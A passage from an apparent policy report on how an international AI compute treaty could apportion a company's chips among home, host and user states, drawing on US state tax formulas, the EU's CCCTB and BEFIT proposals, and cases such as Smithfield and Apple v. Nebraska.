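B's figure is 166,667 H100-equivalents under equal weights and 50,000 with use alone. If the company adds a data centre in B with another 100,000 H100-equivalents, B's figure rises by 36,667 under equal weights but by only 5,000 with use alone. With use alone, A's figure rises by 40,000 and C's by 55,000.

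A would support B, because A's figure is also lowest, at 400,000, when the formula counts only use. Both states would prefer to leave use out of a tax formula, but under a cap they would vote for use alone. C would insist on chips alone, which would cut its figure from 550,000 to 100,000. It could not win a vote among the three states, but it could refuse to join. The formula would then leave 55% of the company's compute unattributed, unless the members had a rule for customers outside the agreement, so A and B would have to offer C something to join.

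If each state could choose its own weights, as *Moorman* allows in the United States, B could adopt use alone without a majority. If A and C kept equal weights, 116,667 H100-equivalents would then be attributed to no state. B's gain would not shrink when others followed, unlike X's advantage in the tax example, because B's figure depends only on B's own formula. If all three states chose the weights in the table that gave them the lowest figure, A and B would count use, C would count chips, and their figures would add up to 550,000, leaving 450,000 unattributed. With a tax instead of a cap, each state would choose its highest figure, and the three would claim 1,600,000 between them.

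Even a shared formula would fail to limit hardware if it ignored chips. If the formula counted only use, the company could move all 1,000,000 H100-equivalents to B and B's figure would stay at 50,000, well under the cap of 200,000 from earlier examples. If the parties to a hardware treaty would not agree to count only chips, they could at least require every state to give chips a minimum weight. With a minimum of one half, the 400,000 H100-equivalents now in B would always add at least 200,000 to B's figure.

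## Agreeing on one formula, and why the European Union has not

If states under a cap can each choose their own formula, as in the previous section, they report only 55% of the running example's compute: 40% in A, the home state, 5% in B, the host state, and 10% in C, the user state. The other 450,000 H100-equivalents go unattributed. If the agreement instead rewards states according to their attributed compute, A counts payroll and reports 80%, B counts chips and reports 40%, and C counts customer use and reports 55%, for a total of 175%.

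Mixing the factors cannot push the total outside this range, because a state's weighted share is an average of its three factor shares and so lies between the smallest and the largest. The range can widen only if states define the factors differently, for example if C leaves out rented chips and A counts contractors as staff.

A total below 100% weakens a cap. If every AI company had the same total as this one, states with caps adding up to 10 million H100-equivalents could all comply while the companies ran about 18 million.

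Rescaling the shares to add up to 100% would not make the division fair. In the payment case, C would receive 55 ÷ 175, or 31.4%. If C alone claimed only its equal-weight share of 26.7%, it would receive 18.2%, so every state would still have a reason to claim as much as it could. Under the cap, rescaling would attribute 727,273 H100-equivalents to A, more than its equal-weight figure of 566,667, because A has no factor as low as the ones B and C can choose.

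States therefore need to agree on the formula itself. Members of the European Union have been discussing a common formula for dividing company profit since 2011. Unlike American states, they are sovereign countries, and each can refuse to adopt one.

### The formula of 2011 and 2016

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a common consolidated corporate tax base in 2011. A group would calculate its profit under one set of rules and add together the results of its companies in the EU. A formula would then divide the total among those companies, and each state would tax the shares of its own companies at its own rate:

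**company's share = 1/3 × sales share + 1/3 × (1/2 × payroll share + 1/2 × headcount share) + 1/3 × tangible asset share**

The Commission added headcount because wages differ widely within the EU. If the formula measured labour by pay alone, an office in Luxembourg would count for several times as much as one in Bulgaria with the same number of staff doing the same work.

The running example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose, as in the section on payroll, that the company pays employees $400,000 each in A and $100,000 each in B and C.

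| Labour factor | A (home) | B (host) | C (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay alone | 61.4% | 15.5% | 23.1% |
| Half pay, half headcount | 59.0% | 16.1% | 24.9% |
| Headcount alone | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

The EU's compromise attributes about 17,600 more H100-equivalents to C than counting pay alone would. A low-wage state would welcome the larger share if it were collecting tax, but under a cap on compute it would argue for counting pay alone.

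The asset factor covered land, buildings and machines. The Commission left out patents, brands and financial assets because a group can move them easily and could use them to get around the formula. But a company that had spent years on research might then have few assets to count. As a substitute, for five years after a company joined a group, its asset factor would also include what it had spent on research, development, marketing and advertising in the six years before it joined.

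The 2011 system was optional for companies. When the Commission relaunched the proposal in 2016, it kept the same formula but made the system compulsory for groups with more than €750 million in yearly revenue. It also split the proposal into two steps, with common accounting rules first and the formula later. According to the Council of the EU's *ECOFIN report on tax issues* (2025), the 2016 proposals were put on hold because governments had begun negotiating global tax rules through the OECD, and the Commission withdrew them once it had a replacement.

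A state would gain tax base under the EU formula if its average share of a group's factors were larger than its share of the group's reported profit. According to the 2011 proposal, the exact effects on each state's revenue were hard to predict because governments might change their tax rates in response. But investment hubs such as Ireland and Luxembourg would probably lose tax base. De Mooij and colleagues put the hubs' share of American multinationals' assets at 3% and of their employees at 2%. If the hubs' share of payroll is also 2%, they would need 25% of sales for the formula to leave them with the 10% of profit now reported there.

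Those figures cover worldwide profits, so they indicate which states would lose from an EU formula but not how much. States would gain if companies have many workers, factories or customers there but now report the profits elsewhere.

### BEFIT: dividing profit by past results

In September 2023 the Commission replaced the earlier proposals with Business in Europe: Framework for Income Taxation (BEFIT). The European Parliament's *Business in Europe* (2025) shows the Commission's text alongside the Parliament's amendments. BEFIT would be compulsory for groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million a year, and smaller groups could opt in if they prepare consolidated accounts. Only companies and branches inside the EU would be included in the tax base. BEFIT would therefore combine an American AI company's EU subsidiaries but leave out the American parent, much like water's-edge reporting.

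Under the Commission's proposal, a company belongs to the group if the parent holds at least 75% of the ownership rights or of the rights to profit. The Parliament wants to lower this to 50%. The joint venture from an earlier section has 100,000 H100-equivalents and owners holding 60% and 40%. A compute agreement that copied the Commission's threshold would leave the venture out of both owners' groups, while the Parliament's threshold would put it in the majority owner's group. But the Parliament's wording is "at least 50%", so if each owner held half, both would meet the test and the chips could count twice. The American rule avoids that problem by requiring more than half.

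BEFIT adds up the results of all the members, including losses. Suppose a group's company in one state earns €60 million while its company in another loses €20 million, and their past results give them shares of 75% and 25%. Today the first state taxes €60 million and the second taxes nothing. Under BEFIT the total is €40 million, of which the first state would tax €30 million and the second €10 million. The first state's base would halve in a year when its company did well. The Parliament wants a cap on this kind of loss relief. This problem does not arise with compute, because a state's chip count cannot be negative.

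The shares of 75% and 25% do not come from any factors. For a transition period from July 2028 to June 2035 at the latest, the Commission would divide the base by each company's share of the group's taxable results, averaged over the previous three fiscal years:

**company's share = its average result over the past three years ÷ the group's average result over the same years**

In the earlier example, a group makes a machine in a country with a 30% tax rate and sells it through a company in a country with a 10% rate. The high-tax country is allocated $30 of the group's $40 profit if the internal price is $90, but only $5 if the price is $65. Suppose the group charged $65 in the three years before BEFIT, then corrects the price to $90 from BEFIT's first year.

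| Year under BEFIT | Profit the high-tax company reports | Its share under the rule | Profit its country taxes | Group's total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | 12.5% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $30 | 33.3% | $13.33 | $6.67 |
| 3 | $30 | 54.2% | $21.67 | $8.33 |
| 4 | $30 | 75.0% | $30.00 | $10.00 |

The old price affects the division for three years after the group stops using it. The group has no reason to stop, because correcting the price eventually doubles its tax. If it keeps charging $65, the high-tax country's share stays at 12.5% for the whole transition. Past results come from separate accounting, so this rule carries over any profit shifting they contain.

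It also means that tax authorities still have to check internal prices, which a formula based on factors would make unnecessary. To reduce that work, BEFIT treats a company's dealings within the group as low-risk if its income or expenses from them rise less than 10% above the average of the previous three years, and as high-risk if they rise more. The Parliament would raise the threshold to 15%.

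In the example, this test flags the wrong change. Cutting the price from $90 to $65 moves $25 of profit to the low-tax country, but the test misses it because one company's income and the other's expenses both fall. Raising the price back to $90 increases both by 38% and counts as high-risk. The test is better suited to royalties and fees, which move profit when they increase, but companies could avoid it there too by raising them gradually. A royalty that rose each year to just under the 10% limit would be about 45% larger by the seventh year without leaving the low-risk zone.

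The Commission had practical reasons to begin with past results. It wanted newer country-by-country data on multinationals and to see how the 15% global minimum tax would affect each state's base. Beginning this way also has a political advantage, because the first year's division would be close to what states already tax, so few would lose much at once.

The weak point is how the transition ends. The Commission would study possible factors and weights and could then propose a formula. But under its text, the transitional rule stays in force until an amendment replaces it, whatever happens in 2035. That amendment would need every state's consent, so a state that benefits from the old shares could keep them indefinitely by refusing every formula.

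### The Parliament's fourth factor

On 13 November 2025 the European Parliament approved BEFIT with amendments by 370 votes to 160, with 107 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Business in Europe*, large majorities of the centre-right, centre-left and liberals voted in favour, as did all the Greens who voted. Most members of the groups further to the right voted against, and 35 of the 40 voting members of the Left group abstained.

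The Parliament wants the transition to end by June 2033 and would oblige the Commission to propose, before then, a permanent method based on sales, labour, assets and digital presence. It set no weights for the four factors and did not define how to measure digital presence.

A separate amendment on "significant economic presence" comes closest to a definition. It would give a group a taxable branch in any member state from which it earned more than €1 million a year, even if it had no office or staff there. That threshold is about 0.13% of the revenue of the smallest group that BEFIT would cover, so most large online companies would exceed it in most member states.

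BEFIT needs such a rule because it assigns profit first to companies and branches, and then to the states where those are located. A state where a group had customers but no company or branch would have nothing to tax, even if the formula gave sales a heavy weight. The 2011 proposal spread such sales across the rest of the group. A compute agreement could avoid the problem by attributing compute directly to states. C's residents would then count even if the company had no subsidiary in C.

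A digital presence test gives only a yes-or-no result, so turning it into a factor requires choosing a quantity to measure. If that quantity is revenue, the fourth factor counts sales a second time. With four equal weights, C's share in the running example would rise from 26.7% to 33.75%, the same as when customer use has double weight. A digital factor would add information if it counted people who use a service without paying. But a sales factor that measures computation already includes their use, so a compute formula would not need a separate factor for digital presence.

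In its January 2026 *Follow up to the European Parliament legislative resolution*, the European Commission called a formula based on factors potentially "a promising way forward" and promised to consider digital presence as one of the factors. It also warned that the idea of economic presence could add to companies' paperwork. It did not offer to change the proposal, and it reserved its detailed position while governments were still negotiating.

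### A file without a sponsor

The decision belongs to the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 governments meet. A different country chairs the Council every six months and largely sets its agenda. Denmark, which held the chair in late 2025, chose to focus on other tax issues, including a revision of energy taxation.

The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2026* (2025), published in October 2025, still lists BEFIT among pending proposals. At the same time, the Commission announced it would withdraw several other tax proposals, including one on transfer pricing, the rules for setting internal prices. BEFIT's transitional rule depends on those prices, so it would have to rely on each state's existing transfer pricing rules.

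The Council of the EU's *ECOFIN report on tax issues* (2026), which finance ministers approved on 12 June, no longer mentions BEFIT. Its only item under direct tax legislation is talks with Norway about administrative cooperation.

Twelve days later the Commission presented a different kind of reform, the Taxation Omnibus (European Commission, 2026). It would abolish withholding taxes on dividends, interest and royalties paid between companies in different member states. It would also let companies deduct the cost of research equipment immediately, simplify the limits on deducting interest, and speed up the settlement of tax disputes. The Commission estimates that the Omnibus and a companion proposal on information exchange would save businesses about €7.9 billion. The Commission's news article on the Omnibus does not describe a common tax base or a formula. The Parliament, the Council and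 the Commission aim to agree on the Omnibus by the end of 2027, which leaves ministers little time for BEFIT until then.

In November 2026 the European Commission went further and proposed, in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), to withdraw initiatives that had failed to win enough support in the Parliament and the Council. Bonini (2026), in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*, counts 18 of them and names three, on municipal waste, environmental complaints and energy taxation. Even if BEFIT is not withdrawn in this round, no government appears to be pushing it forward, and a start in July 2028 looks very unlikely.

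The failure of the EU's energy taxation reform suggests that the formula alone does not explain BEFIT's trouble. The Commission proposed the reform in July 2021, and Denmark gave it the attention that BEFIT did not get. Ministers still disagreed in November 2025, with "no clear way forward" according to Accountancy Europe's *Tax policy update* (2025), and the Commission gave up on the reform a year later.

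### Twenty-seven vetoes

Both reforms needed the agreement of every member state. BEFIT is based on Article 115 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which the Council must act unanimously but only has to consult the Parliament, so the Parliament's 370 votes are not binding.

A formula moves tax base from some states to others, and because EU tax measures need unanimous approval, a state that expects to lose revenue can block the formula even if the EU as a whole would gain. Supporters of BEFIT point out that states would keep control of their tax rates, but a country that attracts companies with a low rate would have to give up that policy to recover the lost revenue. If a state with a 12.5% rate lost 40% of its base, for example, it would have to raise the rate to 20.8% to collect the same amount.

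National parliaments can also object. The parliaments of Sweden, Malta and Ireland each submitted an opinion that BEFIT breaches the principle of subsidiarity, under which the EU should act only where its members cannot achieve the aim well enough alone. Each national parliament has two votes, and forcing the Commission to reconsider takes a third of the total, 18 of 54. These three had six, so their objections had no legal effect, but the objections did signal that their governments would find it hard to agree in the Council.

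The vote in the European Parliament supports the same conclusion, though its members do not speak for their governments. Eleven Swedish members voted against BEFIT and three in favour. Two Maltese members voted against it, although about nine tenths of the voting members in each of their political groups supported it. Polish members split 24 to 24, so the resistance extended beyond small countries and those that filed objections.

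The Parliament gives several replies to the subsidiarity objection. The simplest is that 27 separate tax systems are the problem, so no state can solve it alone. The Parliament cites an estimate that profit shifting cost EU governments about €100 billion in 2022, a fifth of their corporate tax revenue. It adds that a company can sell online in a state without any physical presence there, and so escape that state's ordinary tax rules. It also stresses that states would keep much of their control, including over enforcement and tax rates. After the division, each state could adjust its own share, for instance with deductions for research, as long as large groups still paid the 15% minimum.

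These replies make a reasonable case for joint action but a weaker one for including a formula, because a minimum tax also reduces the reward for shifting profit, and the EU already has one. They also don't address the concerns of a state that gains from profit shifting today, because the €100 billion is the combined loss of the EU's governments, and some of the shifted profit ends up in other member states. If ending the shifting raised as much revenue as the estimate suggests, the states that gained could compensate those that lost and still come out ahead. The Parliament suggests that part of BEFIT's revenue could go to the EU budget, but it does not propose using that money for compensation.

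EU law also allows a group of at least nine states to go ahead without the others. Some members tried this with a tax on financial transactions. The Commission made a proposal for it in 2013, but listed it among the withdrawals it announced in October 2025. A smaller group would not easily solve the problem for a profit formula either, because the states that would lose from the formula would stay outside, and companies could keep moving profit to them.

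### How a compute agreement could settle its formula

The EU's 2011 and 2016 proposals contained a complete formula, while the BEFIT proposal postponed it. None of these proposals has become law, so the European record shows what can go wrong with each approach but not which is easier to negotiate.

If the treaty fixes the formula, every state knows what it is ratifying and the shares add up to 100% from the first day, but states that would lose under the formula can also see this before they sign. A compute agreement has a remedy that the EU's tax proposals lacked, because negotiators also set each state's cap. Moving from a location count to equal weights raises C's figure for the company from 100,000 to 266,667 H100-equivalents. The treaty could raise C's cap by the difference of 166,667, and raise A's cap and lower B's to match the changes in their figures. C would then start no worse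 off than under a location count, although its later figures would still depend on what the company does elsewhere.

Starting from past shares avoids a sudden change for states, but it works less well for compute than for profit because compute capacity grows so fast. Suppose the company had 250,000, 500,000 and 1,000,000 H100-equivalents in the three years before the agreement, and B hosted 0, 100,000 and 400,000 of them. B's average is 166,667 and the company's is 583,333, so BEFIT's method would give B 28.6% of the total, although B now hosts 40%. A state whose first data centre opened after the agreement began would at first get nothing.

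Using past figures would also preserve the effects of past avoidance. In the earlier example of separate filing, the company reduced C's attributed compute to 174,912 by registering a subsidiary in B. If the baseline came from those years, C would stay under a cap of 200,000 without any company or customer changing anything.

Companies and governments that know the baseline period in advance can prepare for it. BEFIT's first shares would be based on results from roughly mid-2025 to mid-2028, and companies have known about the plan since 2023. A compute agreement could base its shares on years before negotiations began, but the records for those years are poor. Inspectors might use purchases and building permits to work out where the chips were, but they would find it much harder to learn which countries' customers used them.

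Letting each state choose its own formula is the easiest option to agree on. It is workable for a tax, where companies would pay too much or too little but states would still collect revenue. With the charges from earlier examples ($100 a year per H100-equivalent in A, nothing in B and $300 in C), the company would pay $245 million if each state claimed its largest share, compared with $136.7 million under equal weights. It would not work for a cap, because the states could report as little as 55% of the compute they had agreed to limit.

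The best choice for a treaty that needs a formula is probably to fix it at the start and phase it in on a schedule. A state's share would begin at its recorded share of the chips and move to the formula over, say, five years:

**share in year t = (1 − t/5) × starting share + (t/5) × formula share**

| Year | A (home) | B (host) | C (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 513,333 | 353,333 | 133,333 |
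| 3 | 540,000 | 260,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 566,667 | 166,667 | 266,667 |

The figures add up to 1,000,000 every year. C would reach a cap of 200,000 in the third year, which gives it time to buy allowances or negotiate a higher limit. Most importantly, the change would not depend on a second vote, because the transition ends unless every state agrees to prolong it. BEFIT's transition can end only if every state agrees.

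An agreement can require unanimity for the weights without requiring it for everything. The Parliament would let the Commission write the detailed rules on which state a group's revenue comes from, without a new directive each time. A compute agreement could likewise leave the table of chip speeds and the rules for locating users to a technical committee that decides by majority. Negotiators would need to separate technical from political questions carefully, because changing the rated speed of one widely used chip can move a state over its cap. The treaty could limit how much the committee's decisions may change any state's total in one year, and leave larger changes to the governments.

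## Checking the figures and correcting unfair results

A committee can keep a formula's definitions up to date, but checking whether a company has reported its chips, staff and customers truthfully requires returns and audits. Even accurate figures can give a state a share that few people would defend. American states address this through court challenges, a relief clause and special formulas for unusual industries.

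### Returns and joint audits

A combined return lists the companies in the group, the total income to divide and, for each factor, the amount in the state and the amount everywhere. A company may file such returns in dozens of states, and the worldwide totals do not always match from one return to another. The Multistate Tax Commission's regulations therefore require a company to disclose when it values property, or defines payroll or sales, differently in different states' returns.

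An agreement on compute could go further and require one schedule that every member receives. It would list the chip models at each site and their dates of service, any tenant with long exclusive use, and both pay and customers' computation by state. The company in the running example could no longer report 1,000,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to one state and 900,000 to another.

BEFIT, the European Union's stalled tax proposal, has a similar arrangement. The parent company would normally send one information return to its own country's tax authority within four months of the end of the year. A team of officials from the member states where the group operates would examine the return and try to settle doubtful items. Each company would still file a national return, and states could audit their own companies, alone or jointly, and would set their own penalties. Letting states set penalties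 would be risky under a compute cap, because a state has little reason to punish a company for undeclared chips on its territory.

American states share auditors rather than tax returns. The Multistate Tax Commission employs auditors who examine a company once for all the states that join the audit. Each state then decides whether to bill the company. For compute, a joint team would also include auditors from states that have no reason to overlook chips in the host state.

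Audits deter companies only if they take place. The Multistate Tax Commission's *Uniformity Developments* (2026) cites a federal inspector's report on partnerships with at least $10 million in assets. These partnerships filed 140,577 returns for 2011 and 334,686 for 2023, but the share that the IRS examined fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%, or from about 3,800 audits to fewer than 335.

With equal weights and the charges from the earlier examples, the company saves $110 a year by hiding one H100 in B, the host state. If inspectors find one hidden chip in ten, the company loses money by hiding chips when each one found costs it more than $1,100 in total. At the partnership audit rate, that cost would have to exceed $110,000, so even seizing the chip would probably not be enough.

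AI compute figures should be easier to check than corporate tax figures, because five companies own at least 71% of the compute and inspectors could examine all five every year. Small owners and joint ventures would be harder to cover.

### Records for each factor

| Factor | The company's own records | Matching records held by others |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | purchase invoices, inventories of serial numbers | chip makers' sales, customs declarations, hosts' leases, grid operators' meter readings |
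| Payroll | payroll accounts, employment contracts | payroll and unemployment tax returns, employees' own tax returns |
| Customer use | usage logs, bills | customers' accounts, resellers' sales, payment companies' records |

Inspectors can best check chip counts by comparing the serial numbers a manufacturer sold with those that owners declared. Power data can show inspectors where to look, but rarely prove how many chips a company has. Suppose the company declares 400,000 H100-equivalents in B. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they should draw 560 megawatts, but the grid operator's meters show 840. The company may be hiding another 200,000 H100s, or its chips in B may be an older generation that uses one and a half times as much electricity for the same computing power. Inspectors would need the purchase records to know which.

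Usage logs can also expose undeclared chips, because a chip can run for at most 8,760 hours a year. Suppose the company leaves 200,000 of its 1,000,000 H100-equivalents out of its return and keeps its whole fleet busy 85% of the time. Its logs for customers and internal training then show as much work as 850,000 H100-equivalents could do running nonstop, which is more than the 800,000 it declared could do. To hide the chips, it would also have to falsify the logs, and some of those entries can be checked against customers' bills.

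Chips are the only factor that inspectors could check largely without the company's cooperation, because a few manufacturers make most of them and a large data centre is hard to conceal. The count might still be rough, as the wide range of estimates for smuggled chips in China suggests, and outsiders would struggle to tell which tenant uses which machines. Governments already hold payroll data, but most of it comes from the employer's own filings. Customer use is the hardest to check, because outside records show what customers paid but not how much computation they received or where their staff used it.

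### Internal and external consistency

Accurate figures can still produce an unfair result if the formula is unfair. The US Supreme Court set out two fairness tests in *Container Corporation v. Franchise Tax Board* (1983). Container, a packaging company based in Illinois, had left its twenty foreign subsidiaries out of its California return, and California combined them with the parent. The court upheld California's calculation by five votes to three.

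Internal consistency requires that the states' shares add up to no more than 100% if every state uses the same rule. External consistency requires the factors to reflect "a reasonable sense of how income is generated". The table applies four rules to the running example. For the last rule, suppose the company has registered one subsidiary in A, eight in B and one in C.

| Rule that every state applies | A (home) | B (host) | C (user) | Total |
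|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, payroll and use, weighted equally | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 100% |
| Chips on its territory, plus its own companies' chips abroad | 100% | 40% | 10% | 150% |
| Whichever factor gives the smallest share | 40% | 5% | 10% | 55% |
| Share of the company's registered subsidiaries | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |

The second rule fails the internal test. The third passes, but under a cap it leaves 45% of the compute unattributed, so a compute agreement should require the shares to total exactly 100%. The subsidiary count meets that requirement but fails the external test, because registering a company doesn't show who has, runs or uses the chips.

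American courts seldom strike down a formula on the external test. In *Container*, California's method attributed about 14% more income to the state than the company's own method did. The court contrasted this with *Hans Rees' Sons v. North Carolina* (1931), where a leather company proved that a property-based formula had assigned about 80% of its income to North Carolina, although only about 17% arose there. A company must show a gross mismatch of this kind to win on constitutional grounds.

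### Section 18 and the burden of proof

Section 18 of UDITPA, the states' model statute, is a relief clause with a test that is easier to meet. It applies when the standard rules "do not fairly represent" the extent of a company's business activity in the state. The company may then ask for another method, or the tax agency may impose one, such as dropping a factor, adding one, using separate accounting or any other reasonable method. South Carolina relied on its version of the clause when it combined Tractor Supply's companies.

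Whoever wants to depart from the standard formula has to justify doing so. In California, that party needs clear and convincing evidence that the standard result is unfair and that the replacement is reasonable, according to the California Franchise Tax Board's *Staff's Brief* in the Smithfield case. The Multistate Tax Commission's model compact also places the burden of proof equally on officials and companies, except that officials don't have to prove their case if the company itself changed methods in two of the previous five years.

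Officials used California's clause successfully against Microsoft in 2006. The company's treasury department traded short-term investments at a profit margin of 0.18%, compared with 31% in the main business. Counting the full proceeds of those trades raised the company's total sales and reduced California's share. Tokens from a tiny model take little compute, so they would distort a token count in the same way.

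### Smithfield's hogs

Smithfield used the same clause to challenge the sales-only formula as a whole. The company is the world's largest hog producer and raised 14.7 million hogs in 2014. Its only plant in California was a small one that made bacon and corned beef. According to CohnReznick (2026), the plant had about 0.29% of the company's employees and made 0.47% of its product by weight. In its petition to the tax board, Smithfield Packaged Meats reported that California had 6.65% of its sales, 1.07% of its property and 0.72% of its payroll in 2014. The sales-only formula therefore assigned 6.65% of its income to the state, while a formula that weighted the three factors equally would have assigned 2.81%.

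California still requires the three-factor formula for businesses that earn more than half of their gross receipts from farming. A farm is tied to its land and climate, so it can't move to California for a tax break. Smithfield argued that it qualified as a farming business. The tax board's regulation didn't count receipts from processed products as farming receipts, which left only live hog sales, less than 4% of the company's receipts. The court held that the statute refers to what a company does, not what it finally sells. By that measure, 61.34% of Smithfield's receipts came from farming, so the company qualified and the court declared the regulation invalid as applied to it.

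The court then ruled that Smithfield would have won under the relief clause anyway, a ruling that matters to many more companies. The tax board's staff had argued in 2020 that when the formula contains only sales, "business activity" can only mean the company's market in the state. Smithfield's California sales rose from $960 million in the first of the four disputed years to $1.2 billion in the last. Its average sales share of 7.7% was below California's 12% share of the US population. The staff added that 61% of voters had approved the sales-only formula in 2012, and that a difference between two formulas' results doesn't prove that either is unfair.

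The judge took "business activity" to cover everything that generates income, including the work of employees and the use of plants. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the judge also reasoned that if only sales could show distortion, nobody could use the relief clause against the state's rules on property and payroll.

The court compared the 6.65% with an estimate that only 1.02% of Smithfield's income-generating activity took place in California. KPMG's *California* (2026) attributes this estimate to the three-factor method, but that method gives 2.81%. Rea Advisory's *When the Formula Doesn’t Fit* (2026) says, more plausibly, that the company's analyst used the comparable profits method. This method uses the profits of similar independent companies to estimate what an activity earns, and tax authorities use it to check internal prices under separate accounting. So the evidence against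 the formula came from the kind of analysis that formulas were meant to make unnecessary. The three-factor remedy didn't follow that evidence closely, since it still gives California nearly three times 1.02%.

Smithfield calculated that its tax for 2014 would fall by about $940,000, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Smithfield Scores Preferred California Income Tax Treatment* (2026). The tax board raised 38 objections to the proposed ruling of February 2026 (Bloomberg Tax, *Smithfield Cements Win on California Income Tax Treatment*, 2026). The judge rejected them and issued the final decision on 28 April. Pillsbury's *California Trial Court Finalizes Ruling for Taxpayer in Smithfield Apportionment Dispute* calls the outcome uncommon. Grant Thornton expects the board to appeal, which could delay a final answer for a long time (*California corporation franchise tax decision favors taxpayer*). The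 decision does not bind other judges until a higher court rules. Similar cases are pending in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

The Multistate Tax Commission has argued that constitutional challenges to sales-only formulas contradict *Container* because they depend on the assumption that only one formula is constitutional. Smithfield won relief under California's own statute, so it did not need that assumption.

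Whether 6.65% is badly wrong depends partly on the arithmetic.

| Comparison | Standard formula | Alternative | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Rees' Sons | 80% | 17% | 63 | 4.7 |
| Smithfield, 2014, against its analyst's estimate | 6.65% | 1.02% | 5.63 | 6.5 |
| Smithfield, 2014–2017 average, against three factors | 7.70% | 3.55% | 4.15 | 2.2 |

By ratio, Smithfield's first comparison shows a larger difference than the one in *Hans Rees' Sons*. Several summaries of the ruling give Smithfield's difference as 600%, although 6.65% is about 550% more than 1.02%. In percentage points, which the tax board preferred, Smithfield's gap is less than a tenth of the gap in *Hans Rees' Sons*. Points are the better measure for a cap on compute because they show how much compute is involved. Each point of the example company's total is 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a state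 whose share doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% gains only 1,000.

### Apple's accumulated profits

*Apple v. Nebraska* (2026) shows that agreeing a result is unfair does not guarantee a fair correction. A new federal law made Apple report its accumulated foreign profits all at once on its 2017 return. KPMG's *Nebraska* (2026) puts these profits at more than $280 billion before deductions and about $160 billion after them. The state included the $160 billion in the income it apportioned and added the $280 billion to Apple's worldwide sales. Apple wanted to exclude the profits altogether or, failing that, to add its foreign subsidiaries' sales from all the years in which the subsidiaries had earned those profits.

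The court agreed that the situation was unusual enough for relief but rejected both methods. To see why, suppose a company sells $100 million a year in the United States, $1 million of it in one state. Its foreign subsidiaries sold $200 million a year for ten years and earned 5% on those sales, so $100 million of profit from those ten years appears in a single year.

| What goes into the sales factor | State's share | Old profit assigned to the state |
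|---|---|---|
| One year of US sales, plus the old profit (Nebraska's approach) | 0.50% | $500,000 |
| One year of US sales, plus ten years of foreign sales (Apple's approach) | 0.05% | $48,000 |
| Ten years of US and foreign sales | 0.33% | $333,000 |

Nebraska's approach mixes profit with sales. Profit is much smaller than sales, so the foreign business counts for too little and the state's share is too high. Apple's approach compares ten years of foreign sales with one year of sales in the state. The court sent the case back to the tax agency with three criteria. The new method must measure the foreign business by its receipts, match the amount added to the factor with the amount added to income, and cover consistent periods. The last row of the table follows the first and third criteria. It is uncertain whether any relief clause allows such a method. Hamilton quotes a speaker at a tax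 administrators' conference who thought that it might be "beyond what alternative apportionment can do".

A similar problem would arise with compute if inspectors found 100,000 H100-equivalents that a company had hidden in B for three years. Adding 300,000 to the current year's base and apportioning them by the current factors would attribute compute to A and C according to this year's staff and customers. It would be fairer to reopen each of the three years separately.

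### Aircraft, trucks and moving workloads

States also write special formulas in advance for industries that the standard one fits badly. An aircraft may visit five states in a day, so the Multistate Tax Commission's airline rule divides an airline's aircraft among states by departures from each, weighted by the value of the type of aircraft. It also divides flight crews' pay and transport revenue by departures. The commission's trucking rule uses the miles vehicles travel in each state, and its broadcasting rule uses the audience. *MTC Panel Weighing Updates To Broadcasting Tax Rule* (Williams, 2026) reports that a panel was redrafting the broadcasting rule in February 2026 to cover streaming, years after streaming became common.

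AI workloads also move between states. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 H100s in state A for 10 hours, then moves to the same number of chips in state B for 90 hours. An airline-style rule that counted each start as a departure would attribute half the compute to each state. The company could then shift the attribution towards B, which charges nothing, by repeatedly pausing and restarting the job there. A trucking-style rule that counted chip-hours would attribute 10% to A and 90% to B, and the company could change those shares only by doing the work somewhere else.

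The trucking rule therefore best suits workloads that move between states, but an agreement needs it only if the base is computation performed. If the base is installed capacity, the ordinary property factor is enough, because the chips stay where they are when a job moves. Data that only passes through a state's cables on its way to a data centre should not count under either rule.

A special formula also requires a definition of the industry. In Smithfield's case, the company earned less than 4% of its receipts from farming under one reading of the definition and 61% under another. If an agreement had a special formula for laboratories that use more than half of their computation for training, a company at 49% could qualify by relabelling some work for customers as training.

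### Relief against certainty

Every exception that succeeds gives other companies a reason to ask for one. After the Smithfield ruling, CohnReznick advised manufacturers with little property or payroll in California to consider protective refund claims. Blank Rome's *Apportionment- Attack the Normal Formula & Argue an Alternative for the Win* (National Law Review, 2026) recommends first arguing that the company qualifies for a more favorable standard formula, because the company typically does not bear the burden of proof on that question, and asking for relief as a second argument. According to the article, complaining about the arithmetic is not enough, and Smithfield won by proving where its income came from.

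Companies can also choose which periods to challenge. The tax board noted that Smithfield's petition left out two short periods in 2013. Smithfield made losses in both, and in a loss year a larger California share gives a company a larger loss to deduct there. If a company wins relief from a compute formula, it should have to use the new method for several years, including years when it would prefer the old one.

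Delay is another problem. The court decided Smithfield's 2014 tax in 2026, by which time most AI chips installed in 2014 would have been scrapped. RSM's *California court finds for taxpayer in industry apportionment case* (2026) notes that companies must generally request relief before filing their return. An agreement on compute could adopt that rule and add a deadline for the decision.

Relief for compute also has to cover all the states at once. When California reduced Smithfield's share, no other state had to raise its own. Suppose a compute agreement counted use alone and C won a return to equal weights. C's figure would fall from 550,000 H100-equivalents to 266,667. A's would have to rise by 166,667 and B's by 116,667, or the difference would be attributed to no state. A and B should therefore take part in the case, and a panel from other states would have to decide it, so each request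 for relief would be a small renegotiation of the treaty.

The agreement could limit these renegotiations by reserving relief for temporary distortions. It could allow a claim only when an unusual event moves a state's share by, say, more than five percentage points from its average over the previous three years, and the share is likely to move back. The state or company making the claim would have to prove both. Apple's one-off income is the kind of event this clause is meant for. Smithfield's complaint would fail because its sales share in California rose gradually, from 6.65% to 8.83% over four years, and the rise was not temporary. A state with a similar lasting complaint would have to persuade the other governments to change the weights. Some unfair results would last for years under this rule, but a company could not get them corrected just by hiring a better analyst than the inspectors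 have.
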